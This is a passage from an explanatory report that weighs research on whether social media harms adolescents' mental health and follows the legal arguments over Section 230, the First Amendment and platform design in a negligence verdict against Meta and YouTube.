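In an experiment, researchers choose at random who quits social media, so the people who quit should otherwise resemble those who don't. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest such experiment, which was run before the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

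Quitting Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either change would move a person at the median to the 52nd percentile. Allcott and colleagues compare these effects with an average of 0.27 standard deviations for psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

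Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111 standard deviations). They are the group closest to teenage girls, so this result understandably appeals to people who think Instagram harms girls. However, the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and the evidence that the effect differed between groups was borderline (p = 0.062).

The time people stopped spending on Instagram all went to other apps, so the experiment in effect compared Instagram with a mixture of apps such as TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. If those apps are about as harmful as Instagram, the experiment would understate the harm of social media as a whole. The comparison is arguably fair for Kaley's lawyers, who had to show what Instagram itself had done. Meta researchers were among the authors, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block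 publication.

The economists also checked what they would have concluded from their data without the experiment. The usual survey methods, including following the same people over time, gave answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions. This is a reason to be careful with the surveys on both sides, including the Manchester one that found no effect.

Smaller trials tend to show larger benefits. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined 10 randomised trials with 1,491 participants and found that cutting down reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.41). If all 1,000 teenagers in the example cut down and had the same reduction, the number below the counsellor's line would fall from 100 to about 63.

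Other reviews of trials are less encouraging. In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants. The participants' average age was 23, according to Yaraloop's *What Happens When You Actually Quit Social Media?*. The review found a small but statistically significant benefit that varied a lot between trials, which it called "only weak support" for restricting use. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), which covers trials in which people gave up social media completely, reports no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

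These reviews disagree partly because they cover different reductions in use and different outcomes, such as depression and life satisfaction. Quitting Instagram entirely also means giving up messages from friends there, whereas halving one's use might mostly cut aimless scrolling. Still, it is hard to trust an effect that depends so much on which trials a reviewer includes.

Another weakness of all these trials is that participants know whether they have quit social media. Someone who has read for years that it is bad for her may report feeling better because she expects to. Drug trials use a placebo to control for this, but no one has devised a convincing placebo for social media.

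Most of the participants were also adults. Leaving Instagram for a month may be harder on a 14-year-old than on an adult if it is the only place where her class makes plans, or it may help her more if she was more sensitive to what people said about her there. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), conducted for the UK government, tried three kinds of restriction on 13- to 17-year-olds, including a limit of 15 minutes a day. It was a qualitative study of how they experienced the limits, so it can't show how large the effect on teenagers is.

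### Project Mercury

Meta ran its own deactivation study, which became public through a court filing by school districts in the federal litigation. According to Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, the company began Project Mercury in 2019 to examine how its apps affected polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social interactions. In 2020, its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

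According to the filing, Meta then stopped further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One employee disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another compared keeping quiet to the tobacco industry's behaviour, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta accused of burying internal study*. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the methods were flawed, and that it has long done research and taken steps to protect teenagers, according to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*.

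Meta's objection has some merit, because bad press about Facebook could lead people to expect to feel better without it. Every other trial of this kind has the same problem. But that is a reason to run a better study, and Meta could have published the result with that caveat. The allegation that it shelved the work instead is damaging mainly as evidence of how the company treated a warning.

Project Mercury adds very little evidence about teenagers. The reported result covers a single week and concerns Facebook, not Instagram. The public filings don't give the size of the improvement, according to Tech Newsday. It could well have been similar to the effects that independent researchers had already published. The seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues reviewed had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations.

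### Facebook's arrival at colleges and Australia's ban

A trial that removes a few people from a platform can't show what happens when everyone around them joins it. Studying that requires a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control give some groups access before others. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used one in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened to American colleges in batches in 2004 and 2005, so they could compare students who had just got it with students at colleges still waiting for it.

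Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived at their college. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin thought this was because students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. Their study is some of the best evidence that social media can cause harm, because students didn't choose when their college would get Facebook and weren't told they were in an experiment. But Facebook was a very different product then. As Allcott and colleagues note, it had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its later user base. The study therefore can't show that endless feeds or ranking algorithms do damage, and it again concerns adults.

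Australia may provide a better test. On 10 December 2025, it began requiring 10 platforms, including Instagram and TikTok, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and about three months after it. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms. Daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds fell from 78% to 69%, but there was no clear difference between children just under 16 and those just over it.

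Barnes and colleagues could easily have missed a modest change, because they chose their sample of 408 participants to detect a drop in daily use from 90% to 45%. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and families and did find a decline. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using any of the platforms, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

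The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues, who support Australia's ban, pointed out that platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts belonging to an estimated 2.5 million children, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*. However, many children evidently kept other accounts or opened new ones.

None of this measures mental health, which the ban was partly meant to protect. Most parents and children surveyed for the Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026) said the ban had been good for children's mental health. About half of the children still had at least some of their accounts, so these answers probably partly reflect hope. Barnes and colleagues planned a second follow-up for December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that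 will measure children's mental health in four waves. But if children keep evading the ban, these studies may show no improvement even if social media is harmful, because so few children will have stopped using it.

### The dispute between Haidt and Odgers

Haidt, his research partner Zach Rausch and the psychologist Jean Twenge argue that social media is a major cause of the rise in teenage depression. They first point to its timing. The share of American adolescents reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose by half between 2011 and 2021, to 42%, and most teenagers got smartphones and moved their social lives onto them in the same decade. Haidt and Rausch say that similar trends appeared in several other countries around the same time.

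A chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026) uses surveys, cohorts, trials and natural experiments to argue that social media harms teenagers. It describes "compelling evidence" of indirect harms such as depression and anxiety. It also covers direct harms such as cyberbullying and sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish a victim's sexual images. Including sextortion is useful because its harm to victims is clear without statistical analysis. But it doesn't help much in judging claims like Kaley's, since sextortion depends on what another person sends rather than on autoplay or endless feeds.

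Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, rejected the larger claim in a 2024 review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature*. She wrote that she and hundreds of other researchers had looked for large effects and found a mix of no effects, small ones and inconsistent ones. She thinks that where an association exists, it is often because young people who already have mental health problems use social media more or differently. According to a 2019 Boing Boing summary, an earlier review by Odgers and a colleague found that most of what happens to children online mirrors what happens to them offline, and that the risks fall mainly on children who are already vulnerable.

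Haidt and his colleagues answer that small averages are misleading. Orben and Przybylski's figure of 0.4%, for example, combined boys with girls and television with Instagram. The Manchester data support this point, although the researchers who collected them draw the opposite conclusion. The correlation of 0.24 among girls corresponds to nearly 6% of the variation, 14 times Orben and Przybylski's figure. On the direction of cause, Haidt's side can cite Nagata and colleagues, who found that greater use came before depression but depression did not come before greater use, while Odgers's side can cite Cheng and colleagues, who found neither pattern.

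The argument over experiments has been angrier. Ferguson reviewed 27 of them in 2024 and concluded that the average effect was indistinguishable from zero, which he said undermined Haidt's and Twenge's claims. In *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, Shores of Academia accused him of using an invalid design and erroneous data. Haidt and Rausch objected that he had included very short trials, in which withdrawal might make heavy users feel worse for a few days. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed his data, accounting for the length of each trial, and concluded that the interventions do help.

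The trials in the 2025 review of complete abstinence lasted from a day to nearly a month, and longer breaks didn't help more than shorter ones, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. That counts against the withdrawal theory, which is otherwise plausible.

A better argument for Haidt is that no trial of individuals can measure the harm he is worried about. If a whole year group moves its friendships onto Instagram, a girl who quits alone is left out and doesn't get the old kind of adolescence back. The effect on everyone could therefore be much larger than any trial suggests. The Facebook rollout is the nearest thing to a test of this idea. Its effect of 0.085 standard deviations was larger than the one Allcott and colleagues found, but still small. Psychological distress among American 18- to 24-year-olds worsened by 0.37 standard deviations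 between 2008 and 2022, so an effect of that size would explain less than a quarter of the change.

Trends are also weak evidence, because so many other things changed in the same years. They don't always go in the direction Haidt would predict, either. A survey of more than 115,000 young people in parts of England found modest, steady improvements in well-being between 2021 and 2025, according to the University of Manchester's *Teen wellbeing improving after years of post-pandemic concern, major study finds*. Teenagers were still using TikTok in those years, but their recovery from the pandemic could have hidden any harm from social media.

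Social media probably does some harm on average, and more to young girls who use it heavily. There is much less evidence that it caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, though it accepted that some young people could be harmed and others helped. The US Surgeon General had sounded far more worried in 2023, saying that there was too little evidence to determine whether social media was sufficiently safe for children. These positions are compatible, since the evidence can be too weak to establish either population-level harm or safety.

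Most of the cohort studies and trials described here were published after the committee's report. They strengthen the case for a small average effect, particularly in early adolescence, but I doubt they would persuade the committee that social media explains the national trend.

### From the average teenager to one plaintiff

Lawyers divide causation into two questions. General causation is whether something can cause a type of harm, and specific causation is whether it harmed a particular person. Peanuts can kill people, but that doesn't show that peanuts killed a man who collapsed at a wedding. His relatives would also have to show that he was allergic and had eaten some.

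A tiny average effect can also hide a severe effect on a few people. If 1,000 people each eat a handful of peanuts, their average health will barely change, even if two of them end up in hospital. Similarly, the average score of the 1,000 teenagers who took the mood test falls by half a point if each of them loses half a point. It also falls by half a point if 50 of them lose 10 points each and the rest stay the same, or if 100 lose 10 points each, 50 gain 10 and the rest stay the same. The average alone can't distinguish these cases, though the second and third are far worse for the teenagers who lose 10 points.

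Nagata and colleagues rely on a theory that personality, age and family conflict make some children more susceptible to media than others. If the theory is right, Kaley's difficult home was both a rival explanation for her depression and a reason why Instagram might have hurt her more than it would hurt her classmates. But the theory is only about who is at risk, and an average effect that allows for a severely harmed minority does not prove that one exists.

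Population studies can sometimes give a rough idea of specific causation. Some American judges have asked whether an exposure more than doubles a person's risk, because if it does, more than half of the exposed people who fall ill would otherwise have stayed well. The Melbourne figures show far less than a doubling. If heavy use caused the whole difference between heavy and light users, about 22 of every 28 heavy users with high depressive symptoms would have had them with light use too, so the chance that heavy use made the difference for a randomly chosen one of them is only about one in five.

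That calculation leaves out the 22, some of whom may have become more depressed because of social media. Worsening a condition is enough in California, so those people could have good claims too. A plaintiff also isn't chosen at random, and her lawyers can show when her symptoms began, what she was doing online at the time, and what happened when somebody took her phone away.

In Kaley's trial, her therapists and the hired psychiatrists addressed whether social media had harmed her in particular. Krishna, the defence's psychiatrist, could have accepted every study of harm to teenagers without changing her opinion about Kaley. The other plaintiffs can use the same research to show that social media can cause harm, but each will need their own records and witnesses to show that it harmed them.

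## How the court separated platform design from user content

The companies argued that any harm Kaley suffered from using Instagram and YouTube came from what other people had posted, so Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented her from suing the platforms over it. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this argument before the trial and again after it, but it is probably still the companies' best hope of overturning the verdict.

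### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to undo a New York court decision that held an online service responsible for its users' offensive messages because the service had deleted some and left others up. After that decision, the safest policy for a service was to delete nothing. Under Section 230, courts can't treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides, whether or not the service removes some of it.

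Judges in California decide whether a claim treats a company as a publisher by looking at what the company would have had to do differently. Suppose a stranger posts a lie that a baker poisons his customers, and the baker sues the platform for not removing it. His suit fails because deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. But if a bug in the app makes a phone overheat and burn a woman who is reading the lie, she can sue, because the company could have fixed the bug without touching the post.

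Courts have repeatedly refused to protect platforms merely because the harm wouldn't have happened without someone else's content. A platform therefore isn't protected just because the plaintiff might never have opened the app without the post.

### Lemmon v. Snap and the cases against it

Judge Kuhl's distinction between design and content rests mainly on *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed over a photo or video, and many users believed that Snap would reward them for recording 100 miles per hour. In 2017, three young men died in a high-speed crash minutes after one of them opened the filter, and the parents of two of the men sued. The Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead because Snap could have removed the filter without altering anything its users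 posted.

An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), applied the same distinction to warnings. The owner of a modelling website allegedly knew that rapists were using it to find victims and did not warn its users. Section 230 didn't protect the company, because it could have warned them without removing or checking any posts.

*Lemmon* is a good precedent for a claim about beauty filters but a weaker one for a claim about infinite scroll. Snapchat's speed filter, the feature at issue in that case, was dangerous before anyone posted anything, while an endless feed needs posts to fill it.

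Other cases favour the companies. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a website's algorithm recommended a discussion group to a man, and the site notified him when others posted there. He bought heroin through the group and died after taking it. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the recommendations and notifications because they were tools for passing on what users wrote. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 also protected an algorithm that had allegedly shown terrorist material to people likely to be interested in it. A California appeals court had ruled similarly in 2009, after girls sued MySpace over being sexually assaulted by men they met on the site.

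The US Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) without clarifying how Section 230 applies to recommendations. California's courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, even on federal law, so its decisions in *Lemmon* and *Dyroff* don't settle Kaley's case.

### Why the platforms were not products

On 13 October 2023, Judge Kuhl ruled on the plaintiffs' master complaint. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. She rejected the strict product liability claims and two negligence claims that depended on the platforms being products.

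One of the judge's reasons for not applying product liability was that apps are intangible. Courts have applied it to some intangible things, including electricity, but she thought social media platforms were too different. Instagram adapts to each user, whereas every kettle of a given model works the same way.

California's tests for a defective design, which depend on users' expectations and a design's benefits, are hard to apply when users want different things from a platform. Judge Kuhl gave the example of a grandmother who only wants to see pictures of her grandchildren and a business that wants to find customers. Jurors would have no single set of expectations to use. She wrote that applying product liability would be "like trying to fit a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole".

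She thought negligence was a better fit because the plaintiffs were complaining about something the companies did on purpose. They alleged that the companies had built features to keep children on the apps while knowing, or having reason to know, that this would hurt some of them.

Judge Kuhl then found that Section 230 did not bar the negligence claim. She distinguished *Dyroff* and the MySpace case because the injuries there came from other users, who had sold the heroin or committed the assaults. Here, the plaintiffs alleged that the features were harmful regardless of what a child was watching.

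Some allegations in the complaint were plainly about content, such as posts that encouraged girls to be dangerously thin. Judge Kuhl recognised that these "can be read to seek to hold Defendants liable for publishing third-party content", a line she repeated in her *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). But under California procedure, a judge can't dismiss part of a claim at that stage if another part is valid, so the companies had to ask her separately to strike particular allegations. In July 2024 she ruled on which kinds of features Section 230 protected.

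The technology blog Techdirt was scathing about the 2023 decision and hoped a higher court would explain to the judge how Section 230 and the First Amendment work.

The plaintiffs later brought back failure to warn as an ordinary negligence claim. Judge Kuhl's *Ruling on Defendants' Demurrer to Claims for Sex Age Discrimination* calls it a "non product" claim. By November 2025, Kaley's only remaining claims against Meta and YouTube were negligence and negligent failure to warn, according to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025).

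The jury had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform. The verdict forms had no question about a product or a defect, so the jury did not find Instagram and YouTube to be defective products, although people often say it did. The plaintiff's win also does not establish that social media apps are products.

### The federal judge goes through the features

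A month after Judge Kuhl's decision, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on similar arguments in the federal cases. She complained that both sides had taken an "all or nothing" approach, and examined the features one at a time. The table shows how she applied Section 230 to some of these features in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023).

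| Feature | Does Section 230 bar a design claim? | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endless feeds and autoplay | Yes | The companies would have to publish less of other people's content |
| Algorithms that aim for engagement | Yes | Choosing what to show people is an editor's job |
| Alerts about likes and comments | Yes | They tell users about other people's content |
| Appearance-altering filters | No | Seeing her own altered face can harm a child even if she never posts it |
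| Weak age checks and parental controls | No | A company could tell parents that their child is on the app without removing any content |
| No option to limit one's own time | No | Users would choose to see less, and the company could still publish as much |

The first row makes Kaley's success much harder to repeat in federal court. Infinite scroll and autoplay were central to her case in Los Angeles, but under this order they couldn't have supported a design claim in Oakland. She would have had to rely more on filters, age checks and parental controls.

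Judge Gonzalez Rogers has to follow Ninth Circuit precedent, including *Dyroff*, and Judge Kuhl doesn't. But Judge Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning about autoplay is still open to question. If YouTube stopped playing the next video automatically, every video would still be on the site, and people could play it with one tap. YouTube would probably show people fewer videos, but only because they had chosen not to watch more.

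The judge was more generous to the plaintiffs on warnings, letting them claim that the companies should have warned users about all the alleged defects, even those that couldn't support a design claim. She reasoned that a company can issue a warning without changing what it publishes. The companies had barely argued this point, though, so they may do better when they argue it fully.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers also differed from Judge Kuhl on product liability. The claims before her were under New York and Georgia law rather than California law. She agreed that the platforms aren't tangible, and she was unimpressed by the plaintiffs' comparison of downloading an app to buying a storage container. But she declined to exclude every part of a platform from product liability. She cited a Florida case in which the court treated Lyft's app as a product because its design allegedly distracted drivers.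 She dismissed some of the product claims and let others proceed.

In February 2026, she refused to end a Kentucky school district's case before trial. She found that the district had evidence of "actionable defects" that led to compulsive use and were sufficiently independent of content, according to MLex's *Social media companies fail to get judgment against school district* (2026).

### How Kaley's case reached a jury

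Judge Kuhl explained her distinction again in September 2025, when the companies tried to exclude the plaintiffs' expert witnesses. She allowed 10 of the 11 to testify. She wrote that a company wasn't liable for deciding to allow certain content, but could be liable for harm from "a feature or activity that was part of the design or operation" of its platform, as *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reported.

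Several of those experts had said that some of what children see online is harmful. Judge Kuhl called this an "unsurprising observation," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*. Such testimony didn't raise a Section 230 issue unless the plaintiffs tried to hold a company liable for letting that content exist.

In late October 2025, Judge Kuhl refused the plaintiffs' request to throw out several of the companies' defences before trial. The companies could therefore still argue to jurors that the law protected them and that others shared the blame, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* (2025).

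A week later, on 5 November, Judge Kuhl ruled on the companies' motions for summary judgment in Kaley's case. Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led Kaley to watch content, so any harm must have come from the content. Judge Kuhl replied that a feature could still be responsible for harm if it drove someone to keep watching. Meta hadn't objected to Kaley's testimony that infinite scroll had harmed her. A jury would have to decide whether the feature or the content had caused the harm.

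Meta also pointed out that Kaley had chosen Instagram over Facebook because she liked what she saw there. Judge Kuhl accepted that this might be relevant to causation. But there was also evidence that Instagram's features had affected how she used it later, so the content that first attracted her may not fully explain why she kept using it.

Google made much the same argument, but about YouTube's autoplay instead of infinite scroll. It also called the causation issues "undeniably complex". Judge Kuhl agreed that they were complex, but said a jury had to resolve them.

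On the claim about warnings, Meta said Kaley hadn't read Instagram's terms of service and so wouldn't have read a warning either. But her lawyers' expert wanted large warnings in prominent places, not another paragraph in the terms of service. Neither Kaley nor her mother had ever seen a safety warning about Instagram, and her mother first learned of the dangers from the TV programme *60 Minutes*.

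Meta had also asked for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. Judge Kuhl refused because California law lets a judge dispose of a whole claim before trial but not of one issue within it. As a result, the jurors considered the features together and never had to say which ones had harmed Kaley. Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that the judge sent three test cases to trial that day.

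### What the jurors could do with content

Judge Kuhl repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content, according to *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026). For example, jurors could count it against Instagram if they thought its filters had made Kaley hate her body, but not if they thought videos of thin models had.

Separating design from content protected the companies from some damaging evidence, but it also complicated part of their defence. Before trial, Judge Kuhl had allowed Meta to argue that content caused Kaley's injuries. But the design needed to be only one of several causes, so Meta could still be liable for infinite scroll even if cruel comments had also made her depressed.

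It is hard to know how well the jurors separated platform design from user content. On the banner of Kaley's Instagram photos, the filters were a design feature and the photos were content, but viewers could not see them separately. Likes are even harder to classify because Instagram built the button and the counter, but each like is also a message from one user to another.

Courts generally presume that jurors follow their instructions, so the companies probably can't win on appeal just by arguing that the jurors' task was difficult. They would have a better chance arguing that the judge drew the line between design and content in the wrong place.

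### Why Judge Kuhl upheld the verdict

The companies asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial, and she heard their arguments on 4 June 2026. YouTube's lawyers focused on free speech. They wrote that by attacking likes, notifications and curated feeds, Kaley had asked the jury to punish YouTube for "its own expression and what it enabled users to say", according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). They also said the evidence didn't show that YouTube believed it was harming young people and carried on anyway, which punitive damages would require.

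Judge Kuhl ruled against both companies on 9 June. She said that Section 230 did not cover their design choices, and that she had told the jury to leave content aside. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform".

A judge asked to throw out a verdict decides whether the evidence could reasonably support the jury's findings, not which side she believes. Kaley's testimony and Dr Kara Bagot's opinion met that standard. The ruling therefore adds little to the scientific case that design features alone can harm someone.

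Meta's spokesperson told reporters that Kaley's lawyers were trying to "improperly circumvent" Section 230 and the First Amendment, and that the company expected to win on appeal.

### An Instagram full of drying paint

The day after the verdict, Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, asked his readers to imagine that every post on Instagram was a video of paint drying. The app would still have infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations, he argued, but nobody would get addicted. He concluded that people must be getting addicted to the content, and that lawyers were calling it "design" to get around Section 230.

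Masnick is right that the features need content to work, but many products whose makers we hold responsible also depend on something else to cause harm. A slot machine that paid out in buttons wouldn't addict anyone, yet nobody blames coins for gambling addiction. Snapchat's speed filter would also have been harmless if teenagers had found driving fast boring.

The example removes everything anyone would want to watch, so it can't distinguish features from content. A better test keeps the posts interesting but changes their subject. Suppose everyone on Instagram and YouTube posted only about dogs, and Kaley loved dogs.

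| What Kaley complained of | If every post were about dogs |
|---|---|
| Autoplay kept her watching for hours after she meant to stop | Much the same |
| She kept checking who had liked her posts | Much the same |
| Filters changed how she saw her own face | Much the same, if she still used them on herself |
| Bullies wrote to her online | Mostly gone, if they stuck to dogs |

The best reply to Masnick is that a company should be liable for a feature if it would be risky with many kinds of content. Autoplay seems to meet this standard, since Netflix users in an experiment by Schaffner and colleagues watched less without it. Judge Kuhl made a similar point in 2023, when she wrote that the plaintiffs had all seen different posts, so no single type of content could explain their injuries.

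Not all of Kaley's case passes the test. Some of her body dysmorphia may have come from comparing herself with other girls, and that part would largely disappear if the platforms had shown only dog videos. The jury awarded a single sum for all her injuries, so nobody can tell how much of it was for harm that depended on particular posts.

The test may also be too broad. Cliffhangers keep people watching television late into the night, whatever the show is about, and it would be absurd to hold a screenwriter liable for them. One answer is that a cliffhanger is part of the story and autoplay isn't. Another is that a plaintiff still has to prove negligence and harm, which would defeat most suits over a late night. But a company would have to pay lawyers to litigate those questions, an expense Section 230 has spared many companies.

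### Whether arranging posts is publishing

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, made a stronger objection on his blog on the day of the verdict. He wrote that social media consists of other people's content and that decisions about how to present it are editorial. He called the line between design and publication "illusory". In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (2024), he had already said that he vigorously disagreed with both judges' 2023 rulings and wondered if they would survive an appeal.

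His objection is most convincing for the ranking algorithm. Instagram's software chooses which post goes at the top of the feed, much as a newspaper editor chooses the front-page story, often with an eye to what will sell. A teenager would see different posts if a court told Meta to stop ranking them by how long they would hold her attention. The plaintiffs in the federal cases argued that these algorithms were designed to capture attention rather than to inform. Judge Gonzalez Rogers replied that Section 230 doesn't depend on a publisher's motives. Otherwise, any website that made money by interesting its readers could lose its protection.

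Judge Kuhl avoided this problem in 2023 by saying that the plaintiffs weren't challenging algorithms that select what to publish. But at trial the jurors saw a Meta employee's message that the core algorithm optimised for engagement, which is hard to reconcile with what she said. Kaley's lawyers can say that the message showed what Meta wanted and that they relied on other features to prove negligence. But the companies have a good argument that the jury punished them partly for how they ranked posts.

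Goldman's objection is weaker for other features. A magazine editor chooses the articles and their order, but doesn't turn the pages for readers or phone them at midnight about a new issue. Asking for proof of age isn't an editorial decision at all. Section 230 may still bar suits over some of these features, since *Dyroff* protected notifications. But a court could accept much of Goldman's argument about feeds and still find that some design choices have little to do with publishing.

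### The free speech defence

The First Amendment restrains judges and juries as well as legislatures, because an award of damages can discourage speech just as a fine can. It also covers a company's own speech, so it could protect the companies where Section 230, which covers only what other people say, does not.

Meta argued that Kaley's claims would force it to change how it curated content. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them as expression. Judge Kuhl replied that endless scrolling affects how people use the app whatever content it contains, so it isn't like choosing what goes into a collection. In 2023 she had thought the design features were more like the paper and ink in a book of Shakespeare's sonnets than the poems, borrowing a distinction that a judge had drawn in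 an older case.

Judge Kuhl could also point to cases in which speech led to liability. In 1975, California's Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a fatal crash after its contest sent listeners racing through the streets for cash prizes. But in 1988, a California appeals court rejected a family's suit over a song about suicide because their complaint was about the song itself. Judge Kuhl thought the claims of Kaley's fellow plaintiffs were more like those of the crash victim's family, since they were complaining about what the companies had encouraged children to do.

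Judge Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge, found that the First Amendment protected one feature that Section 230 didn't. Snapchat sends users awards for using the app a lot. Section 230 doesn't apply to these awards because they are Snap's own messages, but she held that a court couldn't control when or how often Snap sent them. She reached the opposite conclusion on filters because the companies had described them as neutral tools that other people used to express themselves.

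In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit considered some of the same features in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include social media companies, had challenged a California law meant to protect children from addictive social media. Among other things, the law required parental consent before a company could give a child a personalised feed or show them a post's like count.

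All three judges refused to block the rule on feeds while the case continued. This was of limited use to the plaintiffs because the court held that NetChoice wasn't entitled to bring that part of the challenge, not that feeds fall outside the First Amendment.

The judges did block the rule on likes. They applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling reason to restrict speech and has done so as narrowly as possible, and found that the rule probably failed. Meta can argue that if California can't make Instagram hide like counts from children, a jury shouldn't be able to make the company pay for showing them. Kaley's lawyers can reply that she complained about a combination of features and that her jury didn't ban anything. But likes were prominent at the trial, and YouTube's lawyers listed them first among the features they called protected in June.

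### A defence, but not a way to avoid trial

Meta also tried to stop the federal cases before trial by appealing to the Ninth Circuit. Normally, a company can't appeal a decision like this until the trial is over. There is an exception for some kinds of immunity, such as a judge's immunity from lawsuits over her rulings, because they are meant to spare a defendant from trial altogether. To appeal early, Meta would have needed Section 230 to be this kind of immunity.

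In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction over Meta's appeal at that stage. Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

The decision doesn't settle whether infinite scroll or autoplay is protected. Meta can raise the same defence again after a trial, and an appeals court might then accept it. Until then, the company has to go through trials in which its executives testify and the press reports on its emails. Plaintiffs' lawyers also have a stronger position in settlement talks when the defendant can't delay the case with an early appeal.

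The ruling makes no difference to Kaley's own case, which had already been through a trial in a state court.

### What the Court of Appeal has to decide

The notices of appeal that Meta and YouTube filed in July 2026 left their arguments for later briefs, as ABC News reported, but the motions that Judge Kuhl rejected in June give a good idea of what those arguments will be. The case goes to the California Court of Appeal, which will reconsider questions of law from scratch but will generally accept the jury's view of the facts if there is substantial evidence for it. The main questions are likely to be these:

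- **Does Section 230 protect the features Kaley complained about?** The court could agree with Judge Kuhl, or protect everything that affects how people see posts. It could also go feature by feature, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did.
- **Does the First Amendment protect them?** This matters most for likes, notifications and the ranking of posts.
- **Was there enough evidence that the features harmed Kaley apart from the content?** Judge Kuhl relied on testimony from Kaley and the experts, and an appeals court will be reluctant to second-guess the jurors who heard it.
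- **Did the jury hear or rely on things it shouldn't have?** The companies objected throughout the trial that the evidence was straying into content.
- **Was there enough evidence for punitive damages?** YouTube has the better chance here, since the most damaging emails from senior executives were Meta's.

The court may find the feature-by-feature approach attractive, but if it decided that Section 230 protects the algorithm but not autoplay, it couldn't tell from the verdict forms which of them the jurors had blamed, and a new trial would be a real possibility. California courts overturn a verdict for a legal mistake at trial only if there is a reasonable chance, not necessarily better than even, that the result would have been different without it. The companies would say that the algorithm was central to the case, and Kaley's lawyers would say that the jury had plenty of other reasons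 to find negligence.

Kaley can also rely on the jury's separate finding on failure to warn, which was enough by itself for compensation. *Internet Brands* suggests that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that fails to disclose a known danger, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed warning claims even for features that she otherwise protected. So Kaley could lose on infinite scroll and autoplay and still keep some or all of her money. But the companies would argue that a court can't force them to publish warnings about their own speech, and that no warning would have kept Kaley off the apps. The evidence on whether a warning would have kept her off was thin, since it came largely from what her mother said in hindsight.

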